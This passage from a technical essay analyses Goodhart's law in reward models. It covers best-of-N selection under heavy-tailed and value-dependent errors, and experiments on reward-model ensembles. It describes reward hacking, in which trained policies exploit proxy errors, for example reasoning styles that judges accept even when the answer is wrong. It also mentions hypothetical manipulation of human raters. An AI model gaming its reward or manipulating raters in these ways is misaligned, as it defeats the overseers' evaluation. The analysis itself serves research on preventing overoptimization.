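where Γ is the gamma function and s is the error size that one draw in N exceeds. Since s grows roughly as N^(1/a), the gain shrinks as N^(−1/a). In the good-or-bad example with a = 3, it is about 0.89 × N^(−1/3), so the winner is good with probability 0.59 at N = 1,000 and 0.51 at N = 1,000,000. Halving the remaining gain takes 2^a times as many draws, which is 8 times as many for a = 3 and about a billion times as many for a = 30.

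The peak comes much earlier. Gui and colleagues calculated it for Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has a power-law tail with exponent a, its number of degrees of freedom. When outputs are equally likely to be good or bad, the best number of draws, N, is 5 for a = 1, 11 for a = 3 and between 22 and 24 for a = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly moved these peaks. A high score is the strongest evidence of quality when the error is about √a times its scale, and the best N is roughly the number of draws needed to get one error that large. The scale mainly affects how much developers gain at the peak.

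Their simulations with a uniform V, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, also covered Student-t errors. For a = 2.5, 3, 4 and 6, true value had fallen significantly from its peak by N = 512 at all six levels of correlation between score and true value. Results were borderline for a = 10, and true value was still rising at N = 512 for a = 30. The theory predicts this difference, because the factor N^(−1/a) at N = 512 is 0.08 for a = 2.5 but 0.81 for a = 30.

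A higher correlation postponed the decline and made it smaller. With a = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the drop by N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30. With a = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the best N was 128 and the drop was only 0.02. At a correlation of 0.5, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's ratio is above 1, so following their rule would mean not selecting at all, yet best-of-12 was optimal with a = 2.5.

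Kwa and colleagues' simulation also covered heavy-tailed errors. They gave true value V twice the standard deviation of the error X, which makes the overall correlation 0.89. V was either normal or had a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, and X was lognormal or Student-t with 3 or 5. In five of these six combinations, true value rose and then began to decline at an N between about 100 and 1,000. In the sixth, where V had 10 degrees of freedom and X had 5, it peaked only near the largest N they tried, 65,536. When X is lognormal and V has 10 degrees of freedom, the decline must be temporary, because a lognormal tail is lighter than any power law and V therefore has the heavier tail. They also tried a Lévy distribution for the error, a power law with a = 1/2 and therefore no finite mean, and true value did not rise significantly above the baseline at any N.

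Both simulations show that the decline can begin at values of N that developers actually use.

### How remote the limit can be

For some heavy-tailed errors, the return to the baseline has no practical importance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyze lognormal error mathematically, so they computed expected true value numerically for a uniform V. In one case, with an error a quarter as spread out as the value, expected true value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. In any case, the final rise can't continue. The lognormal distribution is subexponential and V is bounded, so expected true value must return to 0.5 by Kwa and colleagues' theorem. But it should still be above 0.7 at a threshold of 10, which fewer than one output in 10²⁰ would pass, so no developer could sample enough outputs to see the decline.

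Conversely, a few heavy-tailed errors are enough to determine the limit. Suppose one output in a million has a power-law error and the rest have normal errors. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N still eventually returns to the baseline as N grows, because nearly all extreme scores come from the rare outputs. At N = 1,000, however, the rare outputs can change the winner's expected true value by at most 0.1% of the range of V. A developer who tested every N up to 1,000 would see steady improvement and no sign of the later decline.

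### No worse than no optimization

Under the theorem, the gain falls to zero but no further, because selecting on a score with independent error is never worse on average than picking at random. In the good-or-bad example, the share of good outputs approaches 0.50 from above. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang call further selection harmful in their cases with independent error, they are comparing it with milder selection. The average can fall below the random baseline only if error depends on true value.

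Developers who select too strictly lose the benefit of milder selection and waste the extra computation. Raising the threshold from 2 to 100 would reduce the share of kept outputs that are good from 89% to 51%, and would increase the number of outputs generated for each one kept from fewer than two to nearly a million.

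## The case that dependence between error and value matters more

If error is independent of true value, the outputs that a reward model overrates most are on average as good as any others. Critics of this assumption argue that optimizers reach very high scores on outputs where score and value diverge systematically. On this view, the shape of the error's tail matters less than this dependence, and strong selection can produce outputs worse than random draws from the base policy.

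### The objection to independent noise

One reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds it implausible that error and value are independent, because of how people choose proxies. People pick a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar situations, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or even run against it. Smiles on human-looking faces indicate happy people as long as nearly all such faces belong to people. A system that filled the world with smiling replicas would score very high for a worthless result. The reviewer makes the same point about human ratings of AI-written alignment research. An expert's opinion of a proposal is normally good evidence of its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

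In the U = V + X model, this is a claim that X depends on V. If the score carries no information about value in some region, X = U − V falls by one point for every point that V rises there. In an earlier version of the good-or-bad example, 1% of outputs had a feature, unrelated to quality, that the reward model overrated by about 10 points, and selection recovered once the threshold was high enough. In a new version, only one in 10,000 outputs is overrated, but all of these are bad, like the replicas. Every other output is good or bad with equal chance and has a standard normal error. The share of good outputs is 0.94 at a threshold of t = 3, 0.85 at t = 4 and 0.14 at t = 5. At t = 7 it is about 1 in 200,000, and it never recovers. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem, because the score ranks a random good output above a random bad one 76% of the time with or without the replicas.

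Dependence can also arise without deception. One commenter on the essay imagines raters who mark research down because an AI wrote it. AI-written papers that still get high ratings must have made up for the penalty somehow, so they may differ a lot from the papers that usually get high ratings.

The essay itself concedes that independence fails in practice. More complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate, so V and X both vary more among them. In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, its authors explained that they wanted to study the regressional form of Goodhart's law on its own and found it more interesting to show failure even with independent error. They considered the extremal form more important overall, but earlier work had already formalized it. They also defended independence as a rough approximation. Some features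 of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise the rating without making the plan much better.

Drake Thomas, one of the two authors, suggested that a weaker assumption might be enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. The error could depend on the true value V, but it would have to be light-tailed at every level of V and not too badly behaved in other ways.

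### Unbiased errors that depend on value

Kwa and colleagues later gave a counterexample to a natural version of that idea. Let the true value V be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise, the error is zero. The reward model is then unbiased at every value of V, and its error is always light-tailed. If the error had variance 4 for all outputs, expected true value would grow without limit as t increased.

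In the counterexample, an output whose true value is outside the band from −1 to 1 can pass the threshold t = 10 only if that value exceeds 10, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. An output inside the band can pass with a large error, and about one draw in 2 million does. Nearly all the selected outputs therefore come from inside the band.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected true value as 0, but with their numbers the limit is 1. Within the band of V where errors are wide, a better output needs a smaller error to pass, so as selection gets stronger, the selected outputs slowly concentrate at the band's top edge. Their average true value is 0.74 at t = 1, 0.32 at t = 4 and 0.57 at t = 10, and then approaches 1. The example still supports a weaker conclusion, that dependence between error and value caps a gain that would otherwise be unlimited. If the wide errors affected outputs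 with V between −2 and −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than no selection.

The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate about every output worth more than 1, and this accuracy contributes to the problem. When errors are independent of value, excellent outputs are overrated as often as mediocre ones, so they remain more likely to score above a very high threshold. Here the model never overrates the best outputs, so the highest scores go to mediocre outputs that it greatly overrates.

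If true value is unbounded below, selecting for a high unbiased score can make the average true value arbitrarily low. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes how to construct such cases by giving worse outputs larger errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. In one example, true value V has density ½e^(−|v|). The error is zero when V is positive, and +v² or −v² with equal chance when V = v is negative. An output worth −11 then has an even chance of scoring 110, whereas outputs truly worth 110 almost never occur. The base policy has an average true value of 0. Among outputs that score at least t, the average is 1.0 at t = 1, but it falls to −2.0 at t = 5 and −11.5 at t = 100.

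### When the spread of the error depends on value

Gui and colleagues prove a general result for normal errors whose standard deviation σ(v) depends on true value. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability density that an output worth v gets the score s is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

If σ is the same for all outputs, the first term cancels when we compare two of them. The second term then decides the comparison, and it increasingly favors the better output as s grows. This is the optimistic result for normal error. If σ varies, the first term no longer cancels, and it is less negative for the output with the larger σ. This difference grows with s², while the advantage of higher true value grows only with s, so at high enough scores any difference in σ outweighs any difference in true value.

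Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift". Their theorem assumes that the true value V is bounded and that the spread of the error, σ, varies continuously with V and has a single maximum. As N grows, the expected true value of the best-of-N winner tends to the V at which σ is largest, which is the lowest possible value if the worst outputs have the widest errors.

The table shows the good-or-bad example with normal error. The standard deviation is 1 except where the column heading makes it 1.5.

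| Threshold t | Share of good outputs, equal spread | Share of good outputs, bad outputs' errors 1.5 times wider | Share of good outputs, good outputs' errors 1.5 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.9999 |

The same amount of dependence can ruin selection or improve it, depending on whether bad or good outputs have the wider errors. When bad outputs have errors r times as wide as good ones, the two pass equally often at a threshold of t = r/(r − 1), and bad outputs pass more often at higher thresholds. For r = 1.5 this threshold is 3. For r = 1.2 it is 6, which only one good output in 3.5 million would pass. For r = 1.1 it is 11, which one good output in about 10²³ would pass. A 10% difference in spread therefore has no practical effect,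 even though the limit as t grows is as bad as it is for larger differences.

Gui and colleagues simulated much larger differences. They used the same uniform V, from −1.73 to 1.73, and made the error 7.4 times as wide at one end of the range as at the other. With the widest errors on the best outputs, true value was highest at N = 512, the largest N they tried, at all six correlations. With the widest errors on the worst outputs, true value at the four lower correlations, from 0.5 to 0.8, peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 and then fell. The largest drop was 1.94, more than the maximum true value of 1.73, so best-of-512 must have done worse than a random draw. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, true value had not declined by N = 512.

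Ranking well on average did not prevent true value from falling. At a correlation of 0.8, the score had a rank accuracy of 0.828, but true value still dropped by 0.60 between N = 32 and N = 512.

An error spread that grows with the stakes isn't enough to produce the effect. Gui and colleagues also consider a score U = V(1 + Z), where Z is a normal error with mean zero, so the spread of X is proportional to |V|. Selection converges on the worst output if the worst is further below zero than the best is above it. If the two are equally far from zero, the s² terms tie and the term in s favors the best output. In the simulations with a symmetric V, either uniform or normal, true value rose up to N = 512. So the essay's remark that high-impact plans are harder to evaluate doesn't by itself predict failure. We would also need to know whether the worst plans are further from average than the best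 ones.

### When the tail of the error depends on value

Equalizing the spread of the errors would not be enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, and prove that selection still sends expected true value to minus infinity.

In their example V is never positive, and −V has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the base policy's average is −1. Half the time the error is a fixed negative number, which brings its mean to zero. Otherwise it follows a power law whose tail exponent depends on V:

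a(v) = 3 + 1/(1 − v).

The tail exponent is 4 for the best outputs, 3.5 for outputs worth −1, and close to 3 for extremely bad ones, so worse outputs have slightly heavier tails. They are also exponentially rarer, but the advantage of a heavier tail grows with the threshold t and eventually makes up for any fixed rarity. The two effects balance for outputs worth about 1 − √(ln t), which falls without limit as t grows.

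The average true value falls extremely slowly, however. With an error variance of 1, it would be about −3.5 at a threshold of a million, and fewer than one output in 10²⁰ would pass. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a disaster that developers could plausibly produce by sampling. It does matter for testing, because a developer could verify that a reward model has no bias and the same error variance at every quality level without ruling out harm from stronger selection.

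### When value and error are jointly normal

Some kinds of dependence change little. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify outcomes by what happens to the selected outputs as the threshold rises:

- No Goodhart: the score stays positively correlated with true value among them, and their expected true value goes to its maximum.
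- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but expected true value still goes to its maximum.
- Weak: expected true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong: expected true value goes to its minimum.

The maximum and minimum can be infinite. Catastrophic Goodhart under independence is weak in this scheme, since expected true value returns to the base policy's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example is strong. (In their own paper, "strong" means a negative correlation among the top scorers, which can occur in a group of excellent outputs.)

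Majka and El-Mhamdi show that jointly normal V and X produce the benign outcome when Var(V) exceeds Var(X), whatever the covariance between them. For large t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

The numerator equals the covariance between V and U. The result therefore needs only a positive covariance, which the condition on the variances guarantees. If Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and the covariance of V and X is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point on average. But the score is then also negatively correlated with true value in the base policy, which a developer could discover from an ordinary sample. Jointly normal errors can't produce a score that works under light selection and fails under heavy selection.

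The paper's summary makes the broader claim that dependence does not change the outcome when value and error are both light-tailed. Gui and colleagues' theorem contradicts this claim, and the paper's proof covers only jointly normal pairs. When V and X are jointly normal, the average error can rise or fall with true value, but the spread of the error is the same at every level. The failure in Gui and colleagues' theorem comes from a spread that changes with true value.

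Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that a negative covariance raises expected true value and a positive one lowers it. This is true at a fixed threshold if Var(V) exceeds Var(X), but a negative covariance also narrows the range of scores, so the same threshold selects a smaller fraction of outputs. For best-of-N, the comparison usually reverses, because a reward model that tends to overrate good outputs and underrate bad ones exaggerates real differences, which helps selection. With Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.5, the expected true value of best-of-100 is 1.80 for a covariance of −0.4, 2.05 for independent error and 2.31 for a covariance of 0.4.

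### A lighter tail that seems to make things worse

The most direct challenge to the importance of tails is Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example. V is exponential with mean 1, and X has a power-law tail with exponent a and a smallest value of 1. The two are linked so that large errors go with low true value: an output worth v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x^a − 1)). Only nearly worthless outputs have much chance of a very large error, and among outputs with an error above x the average true value is x^(−a). A very high score is almost always due to error, so

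E[V | U > t] ≈ t^(−a).

This is a strong Goodhart's law, because true value falls to its minimum of zero. It also falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At t = 100, average true value is 1/10,000 for a = 2 and 1/1,000,000 for a = 3. When the error is independent of value, a lighter tail instead delays the loss.

The comparison again depends on holding the threshold fixed. The fraction of outputs that pass t is also approximately t^(−a), so t = 100 selects far fewer outputs when a = 3 than when a = 2. If developers select the same fraction in both cases, the limiting formula gives the same average true value, roughly equal to that fraction. At fractions developers could reach, a lighter tail can give a much higher average. Selecting one output in a million gives an average true value of about 0.000001 for a = 3 but about 3.1 for a = 5, compared with the base policy's average of 1.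 When a = 5, that selection needs a threshold of only about 16.5, and enough outputs pass on true value alone to raise the average. In this example, dependence determines the average true value that selection eventually approaches, but the tail still affects how strict selection must be to get close to it.

### Why the tail still matters

For outputs that are either good or bad, Gui and colleagues give a rule that doesn't assume error is independent of true value, V. The odds that an output with score s is good equal the base policy's odds times the ratio of the density of s among good outputs to its density among bad ones. For a wide class of tails, nearly all the top scores come from the group whose scores have the heavier tail or, if the tails have the same shape, the wider spread. The difference in V determines the density ratio at very high scores only when shape and spread are both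 equal, as they are when the error is independent of V.

Critics of the independence assumption are therefore right that it removes the most powerful effects. Tails still matter, though, because the most important consideration in the rule is a comparison of tails.

Tails also determine how much a difference in spread matters. Suppose the errors in the example where bad outputs have errors 1.5 times as wide follow a power law with a = 3 instead of a normal distribution. The extra width then multiplies the chance of a large error by 1.5³, or about 3.4, however large the error is, and the share of good outputs tends to 0.23 instead of zero. If the good outputs have the wider errors, the share tends to 0.77, so heavy-tailed error doesn't cancel the whole gain as it would under independence. If bad outputs have errors only 10% wider, the limit falls to 0.43 with the power law, while with normal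 error the same difference has no effect at any threshold developers could reach.

One pessimistic theorem from Kwa and colleagues, that heavy-tailed scores allow very high rewards at almost no KL divergence, doesn't assume that error and value are independent, although their optimistic results do. They suspect that dependence, not heavy tails, explains why true value fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since the reward models in their own tests appeared light-tailed. Outputs chosen for large errors may have features that people actively dislike. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences.

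If errors were unrelated to value, selection would again be guaranteed to do no worse than random, but some kinds of dependence are better than independence. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that very good plans may be easier to evaluate in some cases, as with formal proofs, which a computer can check efficiently. A proof checker helps because it reliably rejects wrong proofs. Accuracy on good outputs would not be enough, since Kwa and colleagues' counterexample has perfect accuracy there and still loses most of the gain. If there is a fixed limit to how much bad outputs can be overrated, every output above a high enough score is good, even when the errors on good outputs are heavy-tailed.

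## The case for averaging several proxies

If several reward models err independently, they rarely all overrate the same output, so averaging their scores makes large errors much less common. The benefit is large for light-tailed errors, and some of it remains when the size of the errors depends on an output's true value.

### How independent errors shrink

Suppose the errors X_j of the J ensemble members are independent of one another and of V, with mean zero and the same variance Var(X). Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the J errors has variance J × Var(X). Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², and the averaged error therefore has variance

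J × Var(X) / J² = Var(X) / J.

If V and the errors are normal, the expected true value of an output with average score u becomes

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)/J).

When Var(V) = Var(X), the fraction is J/(J + 1). The table shows this fraction and the results of best-of-100 when both variances are 1.

| Reward models, J | Variance of averaged error | True value per point of score | Best-of-100: score | Best-of-100: true value |
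|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 2.58 | 2.43 |

The winner's score falls as the ensemble grows, because there is less error to select for, while its true value rises toward 2.51, the value that selecting with an error-free score would achieve. A developer with one reward model would need about 800 draws to match four models with 100 draws, and about 2,000 to match sixteen models with 100.

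Averaging reduces the frequency of large errors even more than it reduces the variance. A standard normal error exceeds 3 about once in 740 outputs, but the average of four such errors does so about once in a billion.

Averaging also raises the plateau that exponential errors cause. In the good-or-bad example, the plateau was 0.73 for one reward model with an error of rate 1. The far tail of an average of J such errors decays at J times that rate, so the formula from Gui and colleagues gives a plateau of e^J/(e^J + 1), which is 0.88 for two models and 0.98 for four.

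Averaging still helps somewhat when error depends on true value, provided the models err independently of one another on any given output. In the example where bad outputs have normal errors 1.5 times as wide as those of good outputs, bad outputs are still more likely than good ones to pass thresholds above 3, but averaging four models cuts the share of outputs that reach 3 from 1 in 44 to 1 in 32,000. At the best threshold for each, the share of passing outputs that are good rises from about two in three with one model to seven in eight with four.

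### A guarantee for best-of-N

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much true value best-of-N can lose through error. They compare the output that has the highest average score among N draws with the one that has the highest true value. Write X̄ for the averaged error. Their theorem assumes that X̄ is sub-Gaussian, which means that some number v satisfies

E[e^(λX̄)] ≤ e^(λ²v/2) for every λ, positive or negative.

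Roughly, the tails of X̄ must fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with variance v. This v is called the variance proxy. For a normal error it equals the variance, and for other errors it is at least as large. If J models err independently and each has variance proxy v₁, the average has v = v₁/J. The theorem then states that

E[V of the best output − V of the selected output] ≤ 2√(2v ln N).

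The selected output has the highest average score, so its V + X̄ is at least that of the best output. Its shortfall in true value therefore can't exceed the difference between the two outputs' errors, which is at most the gap between the largest and smallest of the N errors.

The second step bounds the largest error. For any positive λ, e^(λ × largest error) is no more than the sum of e^(λX̄) over all N outputs. Taking expectations and logarithms gives

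E[largest error] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N / v), where it equals √(2v ln N). The same argument applies to the smallest error with its sign reversed, which accounts for the factor of 2.

The proof does not require error to be independent of true value, so the guarantee also covers many of the dependent cases in which selection can go wrong. The guarantee weakens slowly as N grows. Moving from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 doubles ln N, so doubling the number of independent reward models keeps the bound unchanged.

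The bound is loose, however. For best-of-100 in the normal example, it is 6.1 with one model, 3.0 with four and 1.5 with sixteen, while the actual losses are 0.73, 0.26 and 0.07. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. When true value can only be 0 or 1, the loss can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.5 is uninformative even though sixteen models would work very well.

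### The first experiments with language models

The early evidence comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023). Having people judge the answers would have been expensive, so they followed Gao and colleagues in using a "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, to stand in for true value. A language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model decided which was better. Coste and colleagues then trained much smaller proxy reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the disagreement among human raters.

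Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random seeds. The seed set the starting values of the layer that produces the score and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the five scores:

- the mean;
- the worst case, which takes the lowest score;
- the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five scores.

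The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500. With 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold score above that of the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean overoptimized, and only with 25% label noise, where its gold score peaked and then began to fall.

The decline had little effect in best-of-N. At N = 12,500 with noisy labels, the gold model scored the mean's choice higher than a single model's choice 57.8% of the time. The figures for the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules were 58.3% and 58.2%.

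The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies, training on the mean produced answers that beat those from single-model training only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the worst case and 59.0% for the uncertainty-weighted score. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

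Coste and colleagues attribute the mean's weakness to the fact that one member's overestimate can still raise the average. Their measurements fit this explanation. During reinforcement learning on the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold, so training moved toward outputs the members disagreed on. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, the variance grew by only about 20%.

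This result conflicts with the simple theory, which favors the mean. The lowest of five independent standard normal errors has a variance of 0.45, while their average has a variance of 0.20, so the worst-case rule should rank outputs less accurately. Penalizing disagreement shouldn't help either, because with independent normal errors of equal spread, disagreement among the members carries no information about the error in their average. The conservative rules' success therefore suggests that the proxies' errors were more spread out on some outputs than on others, or had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

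### Later experiments

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, repeated the test with comparisons made by people. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

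A larger reward model judged whether best-of-N summaries of Reddit posts beat summaries from the unoptimized model. The win rate was 85.3% on average when a single reward model selected the summary, 87.3% with the mean of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with the mean of five from different pretraining runs. Reward models from different runs disagreed more, and two of them picked different winners from the same 16 outputs more than half the time. This fits the theory, since averaging can only remove errors that differ between models.

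Eisenstein and colleagues also found a different ranking of the rules. The mean was usually at or near the top, and taking the lowest score was worse than the alternatives. Afrin and Shihab's 2026 audit likewise found no rule that chose better answers than the plain mean. In reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs overoptimized least often, but some still did. Eisenstein and colleagues were more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues about eliminating overoptimization.

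The uncertainty-weighted rule has also had mixed results since. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) retested it with three reward models. On an instruction-following task, it beat training on a single reward model for both policy models tested. On Reddit summaries, it did worse for all four policy models tested. The smallest policy model's summaries beat human-written ones 6.1% of the time under the rule, compared with 21.0% with the single reward model and 15.7% without any optimization. The ensemble members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but using full-size members didn't help.

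Averaging more diverse models can also fail under long training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, and the average of their judgments was the reward. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy rose at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned styles of reasoning that most judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

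### What the case assumes

The 1/J formula assumes that the members err independently. Reward models trained on the same data do have some individual error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that were trained the same way on the same comparisons but gave substantially different scores to the same answers. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied, so different zero points don't fully explain the variation. Averaging can remove this individual error, but not the error the models share.

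Asking one model repeatedly is the extreme case. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining verifiers (models that check whether an answer is correct), shows that the plain average is the best way to combine independent repeat scores from a single verifier. But this average approaches the verifier's expected score, which includes any consistent mistake the verifier makes. That may be why, in earlier experiments that *FUSE* cites, five verdicts from a strong verifier typically did no better than one.

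Equal variance matters as well. If three reward models have error variance 1 and a fourth has variance 25, the average of all four has variance 1.75, so developers would do better with any of the three good models alone. Weighting each model by the inverse of its error variance would lower the variance to 0.33. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) found that the rates at which 33 reward models and judges picked correct answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighted combinations beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but those weights relied on knowing which answers were correct. With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when labels are scarce. In *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025), counting equal votes from many verifiers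 worked well for choosing among sampled answers.

The best-of-N guarantee also requires errors to be sub-Gaussian, which is a stricter condition than being light-tailed. Exponential errors are light-tailed but not sub-Gaussian, and neither is their average. An average of heavy-tailed errors remains heavy-tailed. Any bounded error is sub-Gaussian, but its variance proxy can be as large as a quarter of the squared width of its range. If four independent reward models had errors that could each span 100 points, the variance proxy of their average, v, could be 625, and the theorem would only bound the loss from best-of-100 at 152 points.

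## Why an average of heavy-tailed errors stays heavy-tailed

Averaging reward models shrinks the variance of the error but doesn't lighten a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the average of several independent proxies is as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed one. (Their formula for the size of the averaged error mistakenly divides by √J instead of J, the number of proxies. As printed, it implies that averaging errors of equal size doesn't reduce them.) Majka and El-Mhamdi hope that combining proxies will weaken Goodhart's law, partly by reducing variance. But variance mostly describes ordinary errors, not the extreme ones that strong selection favors.

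### One large error is enough

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines polling 50 students about their height and their Instagram followers. If their total height is unusually large, many of the students are probably a little over six feet tall. If their followers total 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million. Heights are light-tailed, so it takes many tall students to produce an unusually large total, while follower counts are heavy-tailed, so one student can be enough.

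The same holds for the errors of an ensemble. Foss and colleagues prove that if J independent errors have the same subexponential distribution, then for any fixed J

P(X₁ + … + X_J > x) / P(X > x) → J as x grows.

This extends the single-big-jump principle from two errors to J. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give no proof of their remark, but it follows from this result by a change of scale. The average exceeds t exactly when the sum exceeds Jt, so for large t

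P(average error > t) ≈ J × P(X > Jt).

The factor J appears in front because any of the J members can make the large error. Averaging divides that error by J, so it has to be J times as large to have the same effect.

The approximation is often good well before the limit. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) compared it with simulated sums of power-law variables and found it reliable even for sums of many variables, at values not far from the peak of the distribution.

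By contrast, the average of ten standard normal errors exceeds 3 only about once in 10²¹ outputs, because most of the ten would have to be large on the same output.

### What averaging does to the search budget

For a power law, P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a), and the rule becomes

P(average error > t) ≈ J^(1 − a) × P(X > t).

Averaging leaves the tail exponent a unchanged and changes only the constant in front. With ten reward models and a = 3, any one of the models can cause a large error in the average, but its own error must be ten times as large, which is 1,000 times rarer. Large errors in the average are therefore 100 times rarer than in a single model.

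Neither El-Mhamdi and Hoang nor Foss and colleagues work out what this means for best-of-N. An error that occurs once in M outputs typically appears when N is around M. If averaging makes the error rarer by a factor of J^(a − 1), developers can draw J^(a − 1) times as many outputs before they encounter it. The table gives this multiplier.

| Tail exponent a | 4 reward models | 10 reward models | 100 reward models |
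|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

So the benefit depends strongly on the tail exponent. Averaging ten models allows a search 100 times larger if a = 3, about three times larger if a = 1.5, and no larger if a = 1. If a is below 1, averaging makes large errors more common.

For a fixed, large N, averaging ten models with a = 3 divides the error size that one draw in N exceeds by about 4.6. That size still grows essentially as N^(1/a), the rate that *Rate-Based Causal Discovery for Heavy-Tailed Models* (2026) gives for any power-law tail. It therefore rises tenfold each time N grows a thousandfold, just as it would with one model.

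Developers could add reward models as they increase N, but they would need to add many more if the errors are heavy-tailed. For sub-Gaussian errors, the best-of-N guarantee requires twice as many independent models when N rises from 100 to 10,000. With heavy tails, keeping large errors equally rare over the same increase would take ten times as many models if a = 3 and 10,000 times as many if a = 1.5.

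### Why the gain still disappears

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that expected true value can return to the base policy's average. Averaging makes errors smaller, but the result doesn't depend on their size. Foss and colleagues prove that a sum of independent subexponential errors is itself subexponential, and dividing the sum by J, the number of reward models, doesn't change that. If true value is bounded or light-tailed, the averaged error therefore meets every condition that a single error met, and expected true value still returns to the base policy's average for any fixed J. If both tails are power laws, the outcome depends only on their exponents, which averaging doesn't change.

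The good-or-bad example with power-law errors (a = 3) shows the delay. The figures for ten reward models come from a numerical calculation with independent errors.

| Threshold t | Share of good outputs, one model | Share of good outputs, average of ten | Outputs that pass, one model | Outputs that pass, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 56% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 8% | 2% |
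| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 in 985,000 | 1 in 95 million |

At t = 3 the ensemble is much better, because the average of ten errors is rarely far from its mean of 1.5. At t = 20 the share of good outputs is the same with ten models as with one. Outputs pass that threshold because one member made an enormous error, and such outputs are nearly as likely to be bad as good. The ensemble's remaining advantage is that about 80 times fewer outputs pass.

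(At moderate thresholds the simple rule needs a correction. For t = 5 it understates the chance of a large averaged error by a factor of 2.6, because it ignores the other nine errors, which together add about 1.35 to the average. Subtracting that amount from t first gives nearly the right answer.)

Comparing the ensemble with a single model at equally strict selection is fairer to the ensemble. If developers keep the top 1 in 7,400 outputs, 67% of those kept are good with ten models and 54% with one. Best-of-N with N = 1,000 picks a good output about 80% of the time with ten models and 59% with one. The ensemble's success rate falls to 59% only at about N = 100,000.

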